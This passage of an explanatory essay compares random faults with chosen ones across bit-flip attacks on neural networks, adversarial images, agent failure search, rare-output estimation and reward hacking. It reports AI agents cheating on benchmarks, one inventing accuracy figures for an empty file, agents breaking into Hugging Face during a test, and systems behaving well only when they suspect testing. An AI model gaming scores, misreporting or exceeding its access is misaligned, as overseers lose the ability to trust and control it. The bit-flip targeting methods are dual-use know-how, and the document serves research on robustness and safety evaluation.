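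Researchers have not settled how well this model describes real grids. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023), Hartmann, Deng and colleagues describe an earlier test on data from the western United States, in which the model matched blackout sizes measured by lost power but not by customers affected. Their own data favour the mechanism for outage durations, since operators have to ration repair crews and spare parts. For the timing of outages, they see signs of self-organized criticality, a rival explanation in which rising demand and new capacity keep a grid near the point where small disturbances can grow to any size.

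Nesti and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes are heavy-tailed because city sizes are. When line failures split a grid, the power shortage in each part is roughly proportional to its population, which depends mostly on its largest city. The populations of American cities have a tail index of 1.37, close to the 1.31 for blackouts, and in their simulations blackout sizes had no heavy tail when city sizes had none. If they are right, stronger networks would make large blackouts somewhat rarer without changing the tail index. They suggest investing in local generation and storage that could supply customers during a blackout. If Carlson and Doyle's mechanism dominates, engineers could make the tail lighter by moving some protection from common faults to rare ones, but would have to accept more small outages.

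## Experiments on neural networks: random faults against chosen ones

Researchers can damage one copy of a neural network at random and another in chosen places, then measure both. Records of blackouts and data breaches don't allow this comparison, because they can't show what a search would have found in the same system at the same time.

The network copy with random faults usually receives at least as many changes as the copy with chosen faults, so a difference in damage comes from where the changes land. Because the researchers decide how many faults to inject, their results measure damage per fault. They don't show how often deployed networks encounter memory errors or attackers. The searches are all designed to find failures, so they provide evidence about adversaries and testers, not about optimizers that don't target failures.

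### Two flipped signs

A trained network consists largely of numbers called weights, which a computer stores as bits. One bit of each weight holds its sign, and flipping that bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped sign bits in 48 networks that sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. For many of the designs, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently lower accuracy. Ten chosen flips cut accuracy by more than 60 percent in 43 of the 48 networks. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, two chosen flips cut accuracy by 99.8 percent, leaving it close to random guessing.

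ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so 100,000 random flips hit one weight in 250. If a network of that size survives that many flips more than half the time, fewer than about 170 of its weights, or less than one in 100,000, could ruin it on their own.

Galil and colleagues ran the same comparison on three language models, using 50 mathematics problems as the test:

| Model | Accuracy before | After random sign flips | Chosen sign flips that cut accuracy to zero |
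|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78% | 70% (27 flips) | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% (100 flips) | 14 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% (100 flips) | 32 |

With 50 problems, each one counts for two points, so the small drops in the third column amount to one to four problems. The collapses are a different kind of failure. After two flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated one sentence over and over instead of making mathematical mistakes. This model sends each fragment of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", and the two flips hit two different experts. The damage spread because later steps of the computation read the corrupted results, even for fragments that never went through a damaged expert.

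### Large weights in early layers

The researchers' simplest method for finding these weights is to pick the largest ones in the first few layers, ignoring sign. They can do this without running the networks, and they need no test data or trial and error.

The size of a weight matters because flipping its sign changes it by twice its value. Near the end of training, small changes to a weight θ in either direction no longer reduce the network's error, so the error grows with the square of the change. A sign flip then adds roughly

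2 × θ² × H,

where H measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. If H is about the same for two weights and one is ten times as large as the other, flipping the larger one does about 100 times the damage. Most weights in a trained network are small, which is why random flips usually do little.

A weight's position matters because every later layer depends on the output of the early layers. In image networks, the first layers detect edges and textures, and a single wrong sign can stop a filter from detecting edges. In ShuffleNetV2, the effect of position can be distinguished from that of weight size because the largest weights are in the late layers. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network lowered accuracy by 0.13 percent, while flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers lowered it by 93.9 percent.

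This method ranks weights by a proxy for damage, and when the proxy fails, the chosen flips may be no more harmful than random ones. In Qwen3-4B, 30 flips chosen from the first five blocks of layers reduced accuracy by only 2.3 percent, or one problem out of 50, which was no worse than random flips in the same blocks. The 14 flips in the table worked because the method could choose from the whole model.

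A more refined version runs the network once, forward and backward, on random input to estimate how sensitive the output is to each weight. Four flips chosen this way cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 95 percent, and a single flip cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of ResNet-50 by 99.4 percent.

Defenders can use the same ranking to choose which weights to protect. Galil and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 against a separate published attack that used up to ten flips. Shielding the 250 highest-ranked weights cut the average accuracy loss from 94 percent to 39 percent, and shielding 1 percent of the weights cut it to about 1 percent. They write that shielding 1 percent nullified the attack on every model they tried, but their figures show that MobileNet-V2's accuracy still fell by 44 percent.

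### Which bits count as random

The 100,000 harmless flips were all sign flips. In the 32-bit format that the researchers describe, a weight also has eight exponent bits, which set its scale. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight smaller than 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. One *random* flip of this kind cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78 to 6 percent.

In a model stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so 22 random flips spread evenly over all the bits would include at least one about half the time. If most flips of such bits ruin the model, vulnerable states are not rare, and random errors can reach them without a search. The sign-flip results are good evidence about sign flips, but they do not show that random memory errors are harmless.

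Engineers often store weights as 8-bit integers instead, mainly to save memory. Integers have no exponent, so one flip can move a weight by at most about half its range, and earlier researchers thought the format protected against random flips. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) tested how far that protection extends, using ten reduced-precision models: five for images, one for spoken commands and four for language.

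Spreading up to 64 random flips over all the stored bits left the median accuracy of the five image networks virtually unchanged. The four language models fell to chance, meaning the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, in at most 12.5 percent of runs, and the speech network did so in 33.4 percent.

Reduced-precision networks still store a few small groups of numbers at high precision. In the image and speech networks, these are the biases, constants added to every output of a channel and stored as 32-bit integers. Flipping an upper bit of a bias can push its whole channel to the limit of its range on every input. Abumandour and colleagues measured the effect of a flip as the average squared change in the network's final scores. By this measure, a random flip in a typical bias group had between 65 and 12,000 times the effect of one in a typical group of 8-bit weights.

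When the random test was repeated with flips confined to the high-precision numbers, each of the ten models fell to chance performance in at least 81.5 percent of runs, within 32 flips for the image and speech networks and 64 for the language models. The median successful run needed 24 flips or fewer on every model. These figures assume that every selected bit flips, so they don't account for the difficulty of causing a flip.

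The experiment flipped random bits within a region chosen for its precision and small size, without searching for the worst bit. In the language models, that region holds less than 0.04 percent of the bits, so confining a flip to it takes at least 11 bits of selection, far fewer than singling out one particular bit among billions. The median successful run needed two to four flips, whereas a published attack that reads all the weights and measures the damage on test data needed between 6 and 19 to bring four of the networks to chance. Earlier attacks did not target the high-precision numbers, which were considered too small to hit precisely.

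The speech network shows the same effect without an attacker. It keeps 9.7 percent of its bits at high precision, a much larger share than in the largest networks tested, so random flips often hit those bits. But the high-precision numbers can't explain every failure. In the language models, 64 random flips have at most about a 2.5 percent chance of hitting at least one of these numbers. The failure rate reached 12.5 percent in some cases, so most of those collapses must have started with flips elsewhere.

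### Collapses that chance found

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, looked for such collapses in OPT-125M, a small language model. In each of 500 trials, they flipped bits only in the 8-bit weights of its main layers, each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed near its normal value in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2 percent) it passed 100, the level Liu and Chen count as catastrophic. The highest value was 6,442.

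Each trial flipped up to about 300,000 bits for a model of this size. To find which ones mattered, Liu and Chen narrowed down the faults in several failed trials and replayed them one at a time. Single flips were enough to reproduce a collapse. In the cases they traced, the flipped weights all multiplied the same internal signal, channel 706, which reaches a magnitude of about 6, while neighbouring channels mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. The signal multiplies any error in the weight, so the same flip did about 30 times as much harm there as on an ordinary channel.

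If every collapse came from a single bad bit, the failure rate gives a rough count of the bad bits. With K bad bits, each flipped with probability 0.0003, a trial fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^K. OPT-125M's failure rate of 5.2 percent corresponds to about 180 bad bits out of at most a billion.

The same test on four larger models, with 1,000 trials each, gave failure rates between 0.1 and 3.4 percent. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-7B, where a trial flipped 15.7 million bits on average. That rate implies about 115 bad bits out of 52 billion. Llama-2-7B failed once in 1,000 trials, which would mean about three bad bits in a model of the same size, but an estimate from a single failure is unreliable. Liu and Chen instead chose the flips with a gradient-guided search, and needed 2 to 18 flips to pass the same threshold on each of the eight models they tested.

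These results are evidence against the common claim that redundancy makes random faults harmless in large networks. They are consistent with vulnerable states being rare, because the theory predicts that an enormous number of random errors will sometimes hit one. Liu and Chen call the random test a dense stress protocol, so the 5.2 percent failure rate applies to a model with three in every 10,000 weight bits already wrong, not to one in normal use.

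Their remedy rotates the signals and applies a matching rotation to the weights, which spreads the influence of channels like 706 over many others. The network still computes the same function, apart from rounding. With the remedy, none of the 1,000 trials failed on any of the four larger models. This is strong evidence that it helps Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without it, but weak evidence for the other three models, which had failed only once or twice. The worst perplexity also fell on all four models, including a drop from 934 to 6.4 on Llama-2-7B.

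The rotation also protected against chosen flips. OPT-125M now withstood 78 before passing the threshold and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 98, while the other six models had not passed it after 100. Random and chosen faults had done their damage through the same few channels, so removing that weakness helped against both. The protection covers only the 8-bit weights. Liu and Chen leave out the normalization parameters, which are among the numbers Abumandour and colleagues attacked.

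### Pushed and noisy images

A change to the input leaves the network intact and affects one decision at a time. Sutton and colleagues, whose theorem on nearly overlapping balls predicts a wide gap between random and chosen pushes, also measured that gap. They trained 45 networks, each to distinguish two of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, in small colour images. For every image that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient once and tried pushes of 100 different lengths in that direction. On every task, this caused errors for about 70 percent or more of those images.

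Each of those images then received 2,000 random pushes of the same length as the successful one, 20 times as many tries as the gradient had. Even on the worst task, only 0.26 percent of the images produced any errors. With random pushes five times as long, the figure was typically still below 5 percent.

The simple geometry does not fully explain these numbers. If each image faced a flat boundary at exactly the distance the attack found, a random push five times that long would cross it only in an 11-standard-deviation event, which is far too rare to expect in 2,000 tries. But a few percent of the images did cross, so either their boundaries are curved or they had closer errors in directions that a single gradient missed.

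Ford and colleagues argue that noise and attacks expose the same set of errors, and that an attack finds the nearest one. Their attack takes many gradient steps, and for most images it found an error about as close as expected if the decision boundary were flat.

In one example, a network mistook a noisy picture of a panda for a miniature poodle about once in 1,000 tries. The noise had a typical length of 31.4. If the boundary were flat, this error rate would put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture. The attack found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice containing the original picture, the noisy error and the attack's error, both errors lay in one connected region. When any wrong answer counted, not only "poodle", the attack found one at 0.024.

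If the errors form one set, then training that pushes the boundary away should help against both noise and attacks, and in these experiments it did. Training on attacked images made the networks more resistant to noise, and training on noisy images increased the distance to the nearest error, though each method helped most against the kind of change used in training. Sutton and colleagues, however, found that training with noise hardly reduced the share of images vulnerable to attack and considerably lowered accuracy. The two findings are probably compatible, because the distance to the nearest error can grow while the share of vulnerable images stays the same. An attack that has to change an image twice as much still succeeds if that change is within its limit.

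Ford and colleagues also showed that random noise can help test defences. Some defences only make the gradient uninformative, so an attack that follows it fails even though the errors are as close to the input as before. Noise doesn't rely on the gradient, and networks with these defences do no better in noise than undefended ones. A failed search may therefore mean that the system is safe, or only that the gradient no longer leads the search to the errors.

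### Agents that almost never fall

Testing a trained agent takes longer than testing an image network because each test is a whole episode of many steps. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing and five to drive a simulated car round a track without hitting the wall. They then counted how many episodes it took to find one failure.

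| Task | Random starting conditions (median) | Guided search (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |

The humanoid agents had trained for about 300,000 episodes. Testing the median agent for as many episodes with random starts would still leave a 6 or 7 percent chance of seeing no falls. For the most reliable of the five agents, that chance would be nearly 20 percent.

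A fall either happens or doesn't, so the search had no sign that it was getting close to one, as with the 40 switches whose lamp stays dark until the combination is right. Learning from the final agent's own falls would have taken far more episodes than its training had. Uesato and colleagues instead used earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. They trained a small network on those earlier episodes to predict the chance of a failure from the starting position. The search then drew many starting positions, which takes almost no compute, and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

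Unlike an attack on an image, this search stayed within the ordinary range of situations. It tried only starting positions that random testing could have drawn, so the failures it found can't be dismissed as artificial. However, it relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors, so it would miss a new kind of failure.

On the humanoid task, the search was about 3,100 times as efficient as random testing when measured in episodes, but this excludes the time needed to train the predictor. Random testing took 77 hours on average, while the search took about six minutes plus 70 minutes of training, so the overall gain was about 61-fold. The overall gain on the driving task was 27-fold.

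The gain was smaller still for estimating how often an agent fails. On the humanoid task, getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time took about 510,000 random episodes or 15,000 guided ones, a 34-fold reduction. The gain was smaller because an estimate has to cover every way of failing in the right proportions, while one good guess is enough to find a single failure.

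Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and after 500,000 random episodes 36 of them had never fallen, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. The agent chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one that would have been chosen by random testing.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

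Some failures are too rare or too well hidden for any practical search to find. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, argues that developers will need to estimate the probability of such failures without having seen one. Even when testers find no failure, their method of producing inputs had some small probability of finding one, and that probability is well defined. The post's main concern is a system that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Such a system would occasionally misjudge the situation, and an estimate sensitive enough to register those rare mistakes would distinguish it from a system that is actually safe.

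The post gives the example of a failure that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is independently active one time in 100, the probability of failure is 100^−20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. As with the five safeguards, a common cause could make the true probability far higher. The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet done better than those based on search.

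In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a model given random text would rank one particular token, a word or fragment of a word, as the most likely to come next. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. They picked tokens that ranked first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. If a token ranks first for one input in a billion, that many random inputs have about a 0.007 percent chance of including an example.

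Running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs provided reference values for checking the answers. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in a sample that size, so the reference values for the rarest outputs are uncertain by about half.

The methods that did best search for inputs that produce the rare output by sampling from an altered distribution q that favours them. They correct for this by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original probability of input x. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely as before, a success on it counts as one thousandth of a success. The target token's score can guide the search because the model computes it for every input, including those where another token scores higher.

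One version adjusts each position in the text separately, and it worked better on the smaller models. Another changes one token at a time while keeping track of the whole text, and it worked better on the larger models, probably because their output depends more on combinations of tokens.

The rival approach uses the model's internal signals instead of searching. It splits each recorded signal into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than random sampling but worse than the search methods. The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, but they are only uncorrelated.

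Wu and Hilton describe a case where estimating an output's probability is much easier than finding an input that produces it. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given output, but treating the hash as random gives that output a probability of 2^−256. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, and there may be other ways to estimate it.

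Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the same models and questioned how the methods had been scored. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no example and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The earlier scoring can't handle a zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known answers, which aren't available in real use.

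Parulekar and Liu replaced the scoring rule with one that accepts zeros, and added an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each succeed one time in ten, which is often enough to sample easily. At each stage the program keeps the internal signals that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and requires the next set to come closer still. It varies the copies according to a statistical model of what the signals normally look like, so errors in that model bias the estimate.

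When the scoring weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the right estimator depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A developer checking for catastrophic outputs might prefer false alarms, but one with a limited budget for investigating them might not.

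All of this work concerns single tokens from models with at most four layers. A developer who feared one specific token could block it. Wu and Hilton expect the failures that matter to involve long outputs or a series of actions in the outside world. Nobody can find the true probability of such failures by brute force, so estimates can't be checked against it.

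## Experiments on optimizers that do not aim at harm

The evidence about optimizers that do not aim at harm comes from many systems that optimized an ordinary score and reached states their designers had not intended. These cases are good evidence that an optimizer can reach states that ordinary use misses, but much weaker evidence that those states are dangerous.

### Flaws that evolution found first

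An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidates, scores each one and builds the next set from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories in which such a program surprised the people running it.

In one story from 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary program to design a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but the program produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These controllers braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the computer to store. The stored value sometimes rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score. An engineer would have tried only sensible brake pressures, which would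 never have produced numbers that large, but nothing limited the program to that range.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play Atari games, scoring each network by the points it won. In each round their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each and combined the 50 best. In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one network finished the first level and then kept hopping, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the points kept coming, up to nearly a million, but the game did not advance to the second level. The best earlier programs had reached about 24,000 points.

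The bug appears only after a player finishes the first level in a particular sequence. Lehman and colleagues report that the game's original developers did not know of it after decades of play, although those developers had worked on a different version. The search did not find the bug reliably. The trained network missed it in 22 of 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions. Judging by the average scores, only one of three long training runs found it, and a rival evolutionary algorithm did not find it in any of its three runs.

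GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving candidate fixes, found a different kind of flaw. Its score measured how closely a repaired program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to every candidate. Nobody had guarded against this because human programmers don't usually repair code that way.

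Selection probably had little to do with this last discovery. A program that is halfway to deleting a file scores no better than one that leaves it alone, so the score could not guide the search, just as the lamp could not on the machine with 40 switches. The search tried so many random changes that one hit the flaw. But in Q*bert, the ordinary points of the first level led the search to the place where the bug begins.

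Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. They don't report how many runs produced nothing odd, or compare the optimizers with the same number of random candidates. The stories show that optimizers that do not aim at harm reach vulnerable states, but not how often.

### Picking the best of 60,000 answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy diverges from a goal as selection on the proxy gets stronger. Their proxies were reward models, networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.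 Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n, which keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Either way the reference score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, measured with natural logarithms, the reference score gained about

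- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If choosing the best of 100 answers gave the highest quality, choosing the best of about 5 million would therefore lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

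Best-of-n chooses once among finished answers, without planning over time, and it still overshoots, so the decline doesn't depend on a long horizon. But best-of-n can make any given answer at most n times as likely as before, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. Even at n = 60,000, an answer that the model writes once in a million tries has less than a 6 percent chance of being chosen.

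Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the reference score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimizer's curse would not make the score fall if errors followed a bell curve. Longer answers, for example, might stop being better beyond the lengths in the proxy's training data. The decline was gentler with larger proxies, which had a smaller β. The size of the language model made little difference. The reference score peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and reference scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence, from only two sizes, against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a proxy more.

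Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, that the highest gain in the reference score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They used a reference model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, their rule fitted barely better than the plain logarithm (0.992 against 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit). For the two larger proxies, the difference was statistically significant when the preference labels had no noise.

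The growth is very slow. Their theory sets a ceiling on the gain of σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true quality, K the divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once the amount of data determines the ceiling, doubling it requires raising M to roughly the fourth power, so a thousand relevant comparisons would have to become a trillion. The formula also suggests setting K to about ln(pM), which means choosing among roughly as many answers as there are relevant comparisons. The theory gives an upper limit on the gain from selection but doesn't predict how much harm comes from selecting too hard.

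### Sudden changes with capability

The curves in those experiments are smooth, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where the true score dropped with little warning. They designed nine flawed scores for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained networks of very different sizes on each score.

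In one traffic task, the network controlled a car joining a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys and low acceleration, but the score used average speed in place of journey time. Smaller networks merged, slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the highway traffic never had to slow down, but left the people in the stopped car stuck there. This behavior appeared abruptly at a certain network size, and performance on the researchers' intended goal dropped with it.

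Larger networks did worse on the true score in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. Pan and colleagues made all nine scores wrong on purpose, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how often a carefully designed score fails. In one of the other four cases, from the Atari game, the wrong score rewarded surviving with as few shots as possible, while the true score was the number of points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and won more points, so optimizing the wrong score also raised the true one. A few agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

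### How often current AI agents cheat

Developers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures reward hacking across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

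Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent per opportunity, an agent has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's point that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 percent, while Gemini reached 75 percent and Grok 78 percent.

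The most capable models usually aren't the ones that cheat most, which suggests that cheating doesn't come mainly from skill at searching. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well agents do on visible and hidden tests in long programming tasks. It reports that nearly all models did well on the visible tests, and that the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though never zero.

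*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model but were trained differently afterward. V3 learned mainly from worked examples and exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement and did so in 13.9 percent. In a task that required building a statistical model in five steps, R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The two training procedures differ in more than reinforcement, so the comparison shows that later training matters but not which part of it is responsible.

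The best explanation for these differences is that a model's search ability limits which flaws it can find, and its training largely determines whether it uses them. A model that has learned to refuse a shortcut is no longer strictly indifferent, because it gives some weight to the rule as well as the score. But a low exploit rate can have other causes. Some models that used almost no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks used more on harder versions, so their low rates were partly due to being able to solve the standard tasks honestly. The environment also affects the rate. When Thaman removed the flaws that were easiest to exploit, exploits fell by 88 percent and the models solved as many tasks as before.

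Monitors also miss some cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule, and treats its own figures as lower bounds. Looking only at the best scores would miss even more. The evaluation group METR first inspected suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the same tasks and found far more cheating, because many attempts to cheat had failed (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

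### Unintended states and destructive ones

The argument about vulnerable states requires optimizers to reach destructive states, in which something of value is lost. Most of the recorded cases show only that optimizers reach unintended states, which the designer did not want or foresee. The bug in Q*bert produced points. The pandemic policy in Pan and colleagues' experiment ignored political cost, and the insulin controller optimized the patient's health without regard to expense. Both count as failures by the true score, but they are far less destructive than a blackout.

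Accuracy figures can also exaggerate the damage. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a score that counted citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7 percent. But the score rewarded answers longer than the model's length limit allowed, and the final line with the yes or no was usually missing. Training left the model almost useless, but it also cut the share of questions answered wrongly from about 40 percent to about 4 percent. With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for a missing answer, the average fell only from 0.10 to 0.03.

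The main exception is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to score well on a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026; Mint, *When AI learns to cheat*). This did real harm to a company outside the test, although the agents' score did not depend on harming it.

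The lack of damage elsewhere is weak evidence of safety, because researchers mostly run these optimizers where they can't break anything valuable. Feldt's brake controller earned a perfect score in the simulator because the arithmetic error gave the best score to the most destructive option, but on a real carrier the same force could have torn the aircraft apart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what they target, from surface features such as length, through shortcuts in reasoning and weaknesses of the judge, to the environment itself, including files, tests and logs. Padding an answer can't delete a file, so the first kind is little evidence about physical or digital damage. Agents with access to tools can do much more. AISI warns that harm could grow as models become more capable even if they cheat no more often, according to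 The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Experiments that would measure damage

A useful experiment must record damage separately from the score and hide that record from the optimizer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) nearly meets this requirement. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments, to language models, with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe performance. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the visible reward, but it did not improve the hidden measure and sometimes lowered it. A small grid can show reward rising without any gain in safety, but it reveals little about how large the losses would be in a system where they vary a thousandfold.

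The essay *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment with invented scenarios, graded in advance by whether exploiting the score causes minor or serious harm. After training on exploits with minor harm, models successfully exploited the serious scenarios in 78 percent of cases, up from 28 percent. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller, less capable GPT-4.1-mini. But the researchers taught the models to exploit scores, and all the scenarios had a similar structure. The result therefore shows that the habit spreads to more harmful cases, but not that searching for a high score leads toward harm when nobody has taught the habit.

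The simplest test of whether selecting for score also selects for damage would use best-of-n. A researcher could draw a million random controllers for a simulated system, record each one's score and damage, and count the destructive ones among the top scorers. If 100 of the million are destructive and damage is unrelated to score, the top thousand will include a destructive one only about one time in ten, so finding five would be strong evidence of a link. The same data would show the damage from random choice and from an adversary who ranks controllers by damage. It would also give the share of hazards at each level of selection, which the theory leaves unknown. The test can't cover states that only a trained agent would reach, so testing those would require trained agents, with damage again recorded but hidden from them.

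The damage record also must not share the score's errors. In Feldt's simulator, a damage meter that read the same force value would have shown zero. Gao and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own method, since the reference model and the proxies may share errors that people would notice.

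## Power grids and other networks: simulations and outage records

In a network, losing one part can disable others, so the damage from a fault depends heavily on where it occurs. A computer model allows a fair comparison of random faults with faults found by search, because a researcher can remove parts at random, restore them, and then remove chosen parts of the same network.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared removing nodes at random with removing the most connected nodes. They used two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was homogeneous, with roughly the same number of links at every node, and the other was "scale-free", with only a few links at most nodes and very many at a small number of hubs. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, which rises as communication gets harder.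 In the scale-free network, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random left this length unchanged, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the homogeneous network, the two methods had almost the same effect.

The contrast arises because links are distributed more unevenly in the scale-free network. Under the paper's formula, about 4/k² of that network's nodes have at least k links, so the best-connected 5 percent hold about 22 percent of all link ends. In the homogeneous network, the best-connected 5 percent hold about 11 percent, so an attacker gains less by targeting them.

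Albert and colleagues also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random left path lengths unchanged, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled them. All these percentages come from the preprint, and *Nature* printed a one-page *Erratum* (2001) to the published article.

### The same hubs in different places

*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) argues that the real Internet does not depend on hubs in this way. A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic per second, so one with many connections can give each only a low speed. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators combine traffic onto a few fast ones. The routers in the core therefore have few connections, and those with many are at the edge, where they serve many customers with slow connections. Losing an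 edge router cuts off its customers but hardly affects anyone else.

Doyle and colleagues compared toy networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links. One had its hubs in the middle. Another followed the design of Abilene, an American academic network, and had its hubs at the edge. The Abilene-like network could carry about 118 times as much traffic. The researchers then deleted up to about 20 percent of the routers, each time removing the one whose loss would do the most damage. The network with central hubs was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted. The Abilene-like network held up well, and even after substantial damage it carried more traffic than the other network did intact.

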